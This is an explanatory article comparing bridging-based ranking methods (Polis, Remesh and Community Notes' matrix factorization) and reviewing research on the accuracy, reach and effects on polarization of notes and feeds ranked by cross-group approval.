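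For the combining rule, Blair and colleagues develop one option from Polis's product and another from Remesh's minimum. The version based on the product is called pairwise disagreement. If w is the share of voters who approve of the dividing statement, it is

b = 4 × w × (1 − w) × a_1 × a_2

Across the party division, X scores 0.08 and Y scores 0.35. The factor w × (1 − w) is largest when a statement splits the voters in half. A statement that 99% of people approve of therefore has almost no influence when it is used to divide voters, whereas taking the minimum would make the remaining 1% count as much as the other 99%.

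The name "pairwise disagreement" comes from another way to calculate the score. This method finds the share of statements on which each pair of people who approve of x disagree, then adds up these shares. The total is proportional to the averaged score. Two approvers who vote alike on everything add nothing to the total, so the score is a fairly literal measure of approval by people who usually disagree.

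Apart from a constant multiplier, it is also the only combining rule that satisfies another set of three conditions:

- For fixed group sizes, it ranks statements in the same order as Polis's product.
- When both groups have the same approval rate and that rate doubles, the score quadruples.
- The score depends on how many people approve in each group, regardless of how the disapprovers are divided between the groups.

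A statement with 30 approvers in each of two groups illustrates the last condition. Polis's product is 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases. Blair and colleagues present this as a neutral choice in an unsettled debate. Disapproval spread over both groups might be worse than disapproval from one, but some voting theorists argue that a large, like-minded group of opponents deserves a veto. Like the product, however, pairwise disagreement can favor statements that the groups approve at different rates. With groups of 70 and 30, it gives 0.36 to the statement with 30 approvers in each and 0.30 to one with 42 and 18, which is 60% of each group.

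The option based on the minimum is a family of averages called p-means:

b = (w × a_1^p + (1 − w) × a_2^p)^(1/p)

The number p, which can be at most 1, sets how much a low rate in one group drags down the result. At p = 1 the formula gives overall approval, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest rate. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, a weighted geometric mean takes its place. Across the party division, the example gives:

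| p | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall approval) | 0.695 | 0.65 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Minus infinity (lowest rate) | 0.10 | 0.65 |

X leads only if p is above about 0.73. The p-means also have their own axioms, which require the score to come from a weighted sum of the two rates after some transformation. Multiplying both rates by the same number must multiply the score by that number. For a given number of approvers, the score must be highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The product violates this last condition because it scores rates of 3/7 and 1 above rates of 0.6 and 0.6.

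### Tests on elections and a Polis conversation

Blair and colleagues compared the rules on approval ballots, which let voters approve of as many candidates as they liked, from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The data covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002, and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007. For the p-mean, they used the lowest rate.

In 2007, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. He had the approval of 47% of voters, and his supporters were spread across the political range. Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12. Its winner had fewer supporters, and they were more alike, so that choice is hard to defend under any idea of bridging. The choice for 2002 is more a matter of taste. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval, while the p-mean and Polis's method ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement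 first, with 30% approval but a more varied group of supporters.

The researchers then hid some of the votes and checked how well each rule recovered its own ranking from the complete data. When they removed votes at random, Polis's ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half remained, while the other two held up well. They also imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show. Polis gives priority to comments that people approve of and seldom skip, to comments that reveal more about where a voter belongs on the map, and above all to new comments. All else equal, a comment with no votes has 81 times the priority of one with a great many. When few votes were visible under this procedure, Polis's ranking was negatively correlated with its full-data ranking in both elections.

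Real conversations are often that sparse. In the Polis datasets studied, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%. On three smaller sets of ballots, though, the rules mostly agreed on the ranking, and Polis's method came closer to the others in stability.

Blair and colleagues also prove that their estimates become reliable with enough participants, and that the number needed grows only slowly with the number of comments. But this guarantee is of little practical use. If there are 54 comments and each participant has a 15% chance of voting on each, the formula for pairwise disagreement requires nearly two billion participants to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true score with 95% confidence. The practical case for the new scores therefore depends on the experiments.

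The rules picked different comments in a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, which had 339 voters and 54 comments. Pairwise disagreement picked a comment that something must be done about income inequality and that the policy was "a good if imperfect start", with 72% approval. The p-mean picked a comment that businesses should not pay less than a livable wage, with 63% approval. Polis's method picked a concern that customers would spend less as prices rose, with 59% approval. The correct ranking is unknown because most of the votes are missing, but the p-mean's choice had more approval and more varied approvers than Polis's.

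### Community Notes: a line instead of groups

Community Notes doesn't sort raters into groups at all. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter's researchers presented the algorithm, contrast it with Polis for this reason. It places every rater on a continuous scale, using a technique called matrix factorization that recommendation systems also use to predict how someone will rate a film. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

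r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who tends to call notes helpful.
- f_u is the rater factor, the rater's position on the main axis of disagreement, and f_n is the note's position. Their product raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the ratings that viewpoint and leniency leave unexplained. This is the bridging score.

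Nobody enters the raters' politics. The program searches for the set of numbers that makes the following total as small as possible, summed over all ratings:

(actual rating − r)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

The squared difference penalizes wrong predictions. If two people keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the program can reduce its errors by placing them on opposite sides of zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that which side is positive is arbitrary. A positive factor therefore does not by itself mean left or right.

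The other terms, known as regularization, penalize large values. In the 2022 version λ_i was 0.15 and λ_f was 0.03, so intercepts were penalized five times as heavily as viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights so that the model would attribute as much approval as possible to shared viewpoints before crediting the note itself. They considered it worse to display a poor note than to miss a good one.

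Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that once the raters' numbers are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings on a graph. Each rating is a point whose horizontal position is the rater factor and whose height is the rating minus both μ and the rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at rater factor zero is the note intercept.

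We can now treat X and Y as notes, with group A at −0.5 and group B at +0.5, ignoring μ, leniency and the penalties for the moment. The line for X falls from 0.95 at A to 0.10 at B, passing through 0.525 at zero. The line for Y is flat at 0.65, so Y scores higher. The sizes of the groups make no difference, because each line passes exactly through both groups' average ratings.

X scores 0.525, much higher than the 0.10 it gets from the minimum. When the groups are equally far from zero, the height at zero is the average of the two approval rates, so strong support on one side can make up for weak support on the other. A note that 100% of A and 48% of B find helpful has the same height, 0.74, as one that 74% of each group find helpful. So the common description of Community Notes as requiring agreement from both sides is a simplification, and how much agreement it requires depends on the threshold.

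### The threshold and the effect of few ratings

A note gets Helpful status if its intercept reaches about 0.40. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 as a typical value for both μ and a rater's leniency. Subtracting both leaves X with 0.185 and Y with 0.31, so neither would qualify. With raters of average leniency, a note needs a height of at least 0.74 before these subtractions, and the penalties raise that minimum further.

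The penalty on the intercept matters most for notes with few ratings. When viewpoint plays no part, Goyal and colleagues' version of the formula simplifies to

i_n = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + penalty)

The penalty works like a batch of extra ratings of zero. According to Selvam and colleagues, its size on X does not depend on how many ratings a note has, so it affects a new note much more than one with hundreds of ratings. Their data, from January 2025, had about 69 ratings per note. With that many ratings and the 2022 value of λ_i, the penalty would equal roughly ten ratings of zero.

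Suppose raters spread evenly over the spectrum all find a note helpful. Each adjusted rating is 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. The intercept is 6.6 / 20 = 0.33 after 10 ratings, which is below the threshold, and 66 / 110 = 0.60 after 100. The note would cross the threshold at its 16th rating. The penalty protects against lucky early votes far more than the safeguard in Polis does, but it also delays good notes. If X and Y each had 100 ratings, 70 from A and 30 from B, then under the same penalty X would score about 0.18 and Y about 0.28.

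The 2022 version also required each note to have at least 5 ratings and each rater to have rated at least 10 notes. The program ran twice, and after the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poorly rated notes. Together these filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. In the January 2025 data, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had Helpful status, 4.0% had Not Helpful status, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings or clearer agreement.

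When all the raters are on one side, the line's height at zero is a guess about people who have not rated the note, so it can mislead. If everyone so far is near −0.5 and finds a note helpful, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 tilts the line upward toward zero and can raise the intercept. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, call this property "arguably undesirable". X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of zero, which prevents a note from qualifying on extrapolation alone.

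### One axis, and equal weight for every rater

Community Notes gives each rater only one viewpoint number, so, like a fixed partition, it can miss splits that the number doesn't capture. If city dwellers in both parties like a note and country dwellers in both parties reject it, approval doesn't change along the party axis, and the model treats the split as random variation.

The designers used a single dimension partly because adding a second improved predictions only slightly. When Wojcik and colleagues tested two dimensions, the error on ratings the model had not seen fell from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but X still uses only one. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as tone or humor, and the system would then require agreement across divisions that don't matter. Goyal and colleagues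 add that a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for estimating more numbers per person. They also cite research on the US Congress, where a single dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in votes. This is weaker support for a worldwide system, since American legislators are unusually easy to place on a single scale.

The penalty on rater factors keeps a new rater's factor near zero until they have rated enough notes, so the model treats new raters as neutral. Goyal and colleagues observe that raters who appear neutral have the most influence on a note's score, which helps anyone coordinating ratings from new accounts.

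Their own proposal changes how much each rater counts. In the standard model, two raters have equal influence on the intercept once the program has allowed for viewpoint and leniency, even if one reads the sources and the other clicks at random. Goyal and colleagues multiply the note intercept by a number for each rater, ρ_u, which the program estimates along with everything else:

r = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

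ρ_u is high for a rater whose ratings closely follow the estimated quality of notes, and that person's ratings count for more. It is close to zero for someone who clicks at random. The researchers tested the new model on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, which could shorten the wait the penalty imposes.

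Accuracy here means how close an early estimate comes to the estimate that many ratings eventually produce, because the data include no independent measure of a note's true quality. The weights come from the same ratings, so a careful rater who often notices errors that people on both sides miss would be scored as unreliable and lose influence.

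## Whether notes approved across groups are accurate

Researchers have compared notes that have cross-group approval with the judgments of doctors, fact-checkers and AI systems, and most of the notes do well. But most misleading posts never carry a visible note, even when someone has written one, and the notes that do appear often come after much of the audience has already seen the post.

### The argument from opposed biases

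Partisans have a motive to look for errors that help the other side, and a simple calculation shows how much protection this could give. Suppose a note contains an error that favors party A. A's supporters like the conclusion and miss the error 80% of the time. B's supporters dislike it and look harder, so they miss it only 30% of the time. The error survives if both groups miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

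If A's supporters approve 80% of the errors that favor A, B's supporters approve 30% of them, and the groups make their mistakes independently, then both groups approve 24% of those errors (0.8 × 0.3), compared with 80% if only A's supporters had to approve. The same applies to errors that favor B, with the groups' roles reversed.

The argument holds only if B's supporters can check the note and the two groups don't make mistakes for the same reason. If both trust the same faulty news report, B will miss nearly every error that A misses, so B's approval adds almost no protection.

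These assumptions seem more likely to hold for political news than for science. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how Community Notes raters divide, cites earlier research in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. It also cites a finding that crowds' credibility ratings are closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts.

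Partisan motives seem to make people look for errors. Mohammadi and colleagues describe research in which contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as other contributors, without a marked loss of quality. But partisans also reject accurate notes that embarrass their own side, so requiring both sides' approval can block accurate notes as well as inaccurate ones.

The share of passing notes that are accurate, called precision, can be much higher than the share of accurate notes that pass, called recall. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 proposed notes are accurate, and 12% of the accurate notes and 1% of the inaccurate ones pass. Readers see 84 accurate notes and 3 inaccurate ones, so precision is about 97%, but recall is only 12% and 616 accurate notes never appear. The 97% should be compared with the 70% precision that picking notes from this pool at random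 would give.

### Expert and AI checks of health notes

The best-known accuracy figure comes from notes about COVID-19 vaccines. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Allen, Ayers and colleagues reported finding 657 such notes among 45,783 from the first year after the program's wider launch, and examined a random sample of 205. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers, who included an infectious-disease physician and a virologist, agreed on accuracy in 96% of cases before resolving their differences.

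They judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. With a sample of 205, the true share of entirely accurate notes is plausibly between about 94% and 99%. Almost half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

This was a fairly easy test. Nimit Desai, one of the study's authors, said in *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, from UC San Diego's Qualcomm Institute, that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Many of the posts promoted conspiracy theories. The sample probably came only from displayed notes, since Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, count about 365,000 notes written in 2023. The 97.5% therefore estimates how often displayed notes on one subject were accurate, with no figure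 for rejected notes to compare it with.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison with a stricter standard in *Beyond the Crowd*. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, check 634 English-language health notes with Helpful status and 634 with Not Helpful status against the sources each note cited. A note passed if its sources were relevant and it represented them faithfully. About 75% of the Helpful notes passed, compared with 44% of the Not Helpful ones. Notes approved across groups therefore tended to be better, although the comparison leaves out the large majority of notes, which never received either status.

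Of the 157 Helpful notes that failed, 68 cited irrelevant sources and 89 misrepresented relevant ones. Many of these notes may still have been true. One responded to a claim that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition but linked to a general page on heart disease that did not mention the vaccines. A reviewer who checked only whether the note was true would probably have passed it. This difference in standards could account for much of the gap between 75% and 97.5%.

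Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor. But their comparison did not vary fluency, and raters who never open the links would produce the same pattern. Either way, raters did not reliably check the evidence, which weakens the assumption that opponents will catch each other's mistakes.

### How notes depend on professional fact-checkers

According to Mohammadi and colleagues' review, studies that compare notes with professional fact-checks generally find that contributors and experts agree about which posts are misleading. But their judgments are not fully independent, because some contributors get their information from fact-checkers.

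*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined the links in 664,000 English-language notes. At least 5% of the notes cited a professional fact-checker, about four times an earlier estimate of 1.2%. The share was 7% among notes rated Helpful and 1% among those rated Not Helpful.

They also used GPT-4 to classify 8,000 pairs of posts and notes, half of which cited a fact-checker. Of the pairs that cited one, 44% concerned a conspiracy theory or broader misleading narrative, compared with 22% of the others. A contributor can often show that a photograph is old by linking to the original, but refuting a conspiracy theory takes research that few volunteers have time for.

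Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. The link counts support a narrower claim, because only 7% of Helpful notes cite a fact-checker, and those notes may succeed for other reasons, such as the kind of post they address. But contributors can learn from a fact-check without linking to it, so the share of notes that depend on fact-checking is probably higher than 7%.

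If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, notes on complicated subjects may become less accurate even if the bridging algorithm stays the same. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) recommends using notes to complement professional fact-checking, since volunteers lack professional standards of training, accountability and method.

### An audit of contested posts

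Wack and Warren tested Community Notes on a broader range of subjects, including politics and war. They collected cases from January and February 2026 in which X users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. They then checked which posts had a displayed note in the data released on October 1, at least seven months later.

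| Topic | Any note written | Note displayed | Displayed on posts judged false | Displayed on posts judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| All posts | 15.6% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Posts that Grok judged false were more than four times as likely to have a displayed note as posts it judged true. The two groups were of similar size, so this ratio implies that about 19% of displayed notes on posts with a clear Grok verdict were on posts it judged true.

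That doesn't make 19% of the notes wrong. Wack and Warren had another AI model, Claude, classify what the notes on these posts objected to. In 57% of them, the note said the post's central claim was false, which directly contradicts Grok's verdict. Another 37% accepted or did not dispute the central claim, but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. Direct contradictions therefore make up roughly 11% of displayed notes with a clear verdict.

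In those cases either the note or Grok could be wrong. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, an AI search service, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Human experts aren't a much more reliable standard. In earlier research that Wack and Warren cite, an older version of Grok agreed with individual fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

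Grok could rarely have copied the notes, because only 5.7% of them were on display before anyone first asked Grok. But Grok's verdicts may have influenced the raters, because it usually answered in public within about a minute and they could have read its answer before judging a note.

False posts about politics were about four times as likely as true ones to carry a note, compared with about six times for war and two and a half times for health. This pattern fits the argument from opposed biases, but the health figures come from only a few dozen displayed notes, so the difference may be due to chance. There is no sign here that notes which pass on political subjects are less accurate than the rest.

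Political notes seem less likely to get approval across groups. Of the political posts with at least one note, 13% had a note on display, the lowest share of the ten named topics, compared with 34% for technology. Part of this gap may come from notes that defend a post as accurate, because X does not display them.

### Accurate notes that never appear

The ban on displaying notes that defend a post also lowers the overall pass rate. The 7.9% pass rate in Selvam and colleagues' January 2025 data counts every proposed note, including those that X's rules exclude. In the October 2026 data, 267,538 of 3.13 million notes (8.5%) had Helpful status. Leaving out the notes that defend posts raises this to 10.6%.

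On the posts in Wack and Warren's audit, raters marked the excluded notes Helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Some accurate notes therefore stay hidden no matter how much approval they receive.

Other notes stay undecided because few people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the 10 ratings that notes need in practice to reach Helpful status. The researchers work on Community Notes at the company that runs X.

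More ratings would not settle the status of every note, though. In June 2026, among human-written notes with at least 10 ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were Helpful, 9.0% were Not Helpful, and the remaining four-fifths were undecided. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post in Mohammadi and colleagues' four years of data, and none had reached Helpful status when they wrote their paper.

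These pass rates don't measure recall, the share of accurate notes that appear, because many undecided notes may be wrong or unnecessary. To estimate recall, someone must first identify the accurate notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this for the 2024 US presidential election and found that 74% of the accurate notes never appeared, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. That figure depends on the group's own selection and judgments, but other research in their review also suggests that accurate notes go unpublished, finding that they are less likely to become Helpful on more polarizing subjects.

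Wack and Warren's audit also gives a rough estimate of the share of false posts that were corrected. Contributors wrote a note calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and 27.5% of the posts with such a note displayed one. Multiplying the two gives the 7.0% in the table. Most false posts went uncorrected because nobody wrote such a note, and most of the others because no such note passed.

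The evidence therefore suggests that notes approved across groups are usually accurate, with the strongest support for notes about plain factual errors. It also suggests that most accurate notes do not win this approval. A developer who used approval scores as a reward could not treat a low score as a sign of falsehood, and would often penalize a model for accurate writing on divisive subjects.

### What displayed notes do to belief and trust

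Wojcik and colleagues used a different test, calling a note informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the main claim of a misleading tweet. They surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022, showing some only a tweet and others the tweet with its note.

In the December survey, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm reduced agreement with the tweet's claim by 41%. Notes chosen by a supermajority rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", reduced it by 22%, no more than the average for all the notes tested. This suggests that the algorithm chose more effective notes because it accounted for raters' viewpoints instead of only counting votes.

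However, the researchers used the December results to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to look better in those results than it is. In the April survey the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included some notes that scored slightly too low for display. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The survey did not check whether the notes were true. A convincing but false note on an accurate tweet would have counted as a success, so the results are evidence of accuracy only if contributors chose tweets that really were misleading. The effect was no longer significant when respondents judged the tweet's accuracy instead of its main claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people call a tweet accurate because it expresses a larger truth, even after they accept that its facts are wrong.

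Borenstein and colleagues summarize an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. Regardless of their politics, they also trusted notes more than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". The notes gave reasons and the labels did not, so the explanations may account for the extra trust. People might trust a professional fact-checker's explanation just as much.

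### Late notes and the spread of posts

When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users in 2022, they were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes than users who saw no notes. But an experiment on individual users can't measure how far a post would have spread without its note, because when one person doesn't share it, fewer others see it.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of displaying a note, using 40,078 posts that attracted proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes were never displayed. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts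 before its note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the post and this average after the note appeared.

| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because they include everything that happened before the note arrived. The same distinction helps explain why two results from Chuai and colleagues seem to conflict. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), they compared posts from before and after the program's expansion and found no significant effect on retweets or likes. They suggested delay as a likely reason. In a later study they followed individual posts and, as Miller and colleagues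 report, found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

Estimates of the delay vary with the starting point and the kind of post. Mohammadi and colleagues put the average wait for Helpful status at 26 hours. For health posts, Wu and colleagues found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the first verdict. Another study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found an average wait of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

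Part of this delay comes from the method, since the algorithm requires enough ratings from both sides before a note appears. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%. The reduction was 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for those that took 23 to 47 hours, and 0.1% for those that took longer. Posts in this last group also gained more new views than their synthetic controls, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts people had stopped looking at.

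## Whether ranking by cross-group approval reduces polarization

Community Notes provides evidence for the claim about deception. To test the claim about division, researchers have changed people's feeds and then asked how they feel about the other party. Showing people fewer hostile posts seems to make them feel slightly warmer toward their opponents. There is much less evidence about cross-group approval itself. The closest test used a language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would like, and found no clear effect.

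### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feed for 806 American users in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

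The study's results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much a quantity normally varies. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other party, each by 0.24 SD, and angrier by 0.47 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Reading the political tweets the algorithm chose also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

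Users wanted these political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so asking users what they want does not replace asking their opponents too.

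These ratings capture how people felt just after reading a tweet. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for a more lasting effect by randomly assigning active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people.

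Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarization. Switching it on made people use X more and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, but switching it off did not move views back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists and that people kept following them after it was switched off, which helps explain why the shift did not reverse.

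A chronological feed is a weak test of bridging, however, because it still shows any hostile posts from accounts the user follows. A system that ranks those posts lower might reduce polarization more.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems, which they call rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the US presidential election.

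Participants installed an extension for the Chrome browser on a desktop or laptop computer. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group and one-seventh to each ranker. The control group's posts went through the same server but came back in their original order. The rankers worked as follows:

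- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they scored well on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores came from models that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had trained on comments labeled by people.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six qualities but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
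- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed. The new posts were mainly ones that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to like.
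- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, choosing topics similar to those already in the person's feed. These posts made up at most 15% of what the person saw.

Diverse Approval was the only ranker designed to estimate cross-group approval. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names scored posts on how they were written, regardless of who approved of them.

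Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and make up the main sample. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 5,700 people answered the survey just before the election and only 3,739 answered the one in January, but response rates did not differ significantly between the ranker groups and the control group.

### Slightly less polarization, slightly worse experiences

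The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. A negative number means less affective polarization in the second column and worse experiences on the platforms in the third. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Ranker | Polarization, SD (95% interval) | Experience, SD | Facebook, minutes per day | X, minutes per day | Reddit, minutes per day |
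|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
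| All five, as published | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. Taken together, the rankers lowered the index by 0.027 SD. They also narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth.

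The evidence for even this small effect is not strong. The 95% interval for the thermometer gap alone runs from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1. The result for the whole index is statistically significant, but it was one of ten primary outcomes and would not remain significant after a strict correction for that number of tests. In its favor, the researchers registered the index in advance, four of the five rankers were designed to lower it, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

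About half of the reduction came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and half from feeling warmer toward the opposing party. Both changes count as lower affective polarization, but only the warmer feelings resemble the mutual trust that Ovadya and Thorburn set as the goal of bridging.

Two rankers had significant effects individually: Add News and the Jigsaw ranker that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. Neither used cross-group approval. Moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to show that any ranker was better than another.

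Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because political news can be depressing and posts that contradict people's expectations can annoy them. Both also showed people posts from accounts they did not follow.

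The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports such violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

According to the published averages, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that less polarizing feeds need not hurt a platform's business. But the published averages may cover only two of the five rankers. They match the averages for the two Jigsaw rankers to within a thousandth of a minute, while a simple average of all five rankers' separate results shows a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.13 on X.

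These effects come from a small part of people's time online. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in browsers the extension could reach. The extension could not change what they saw on their phones.

### A language model's guess about approval

The Diverse Approval ranker drew on recent posts from news outlets, politicians, civil society groups and other chosen sources. For each post, GPT-4o-mini predicted on a scale of 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3. Among qualifying posts, the ranker favored those whose lower score was highest, which is Remesh's minimum rule applied to predictions instead of votes.

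The ranker relied on bridging scores, which predicted whether Republicans and Democrats would approve of a post, without requiring anyone from either party to approve it. The researchers tested the model that identified political and social posts, which was right on 89.3% of examples labeled by people, but they did not systematically validate the bridging scores. Those predictions could be wrong, so the ranker may often have inserted posts that one party disliked.

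Its estimated effect on polarization was −0.011 SD, the smallest of the five. The 95% interval runs from −0.046 to 0.024, so the true effect could be a slight increase, zero, or a reduction as large as the best rankers achieved. The experiment therefore can't show whether the idea failed, the predictions were poor, or the dose was too small to produce a detectable effect.

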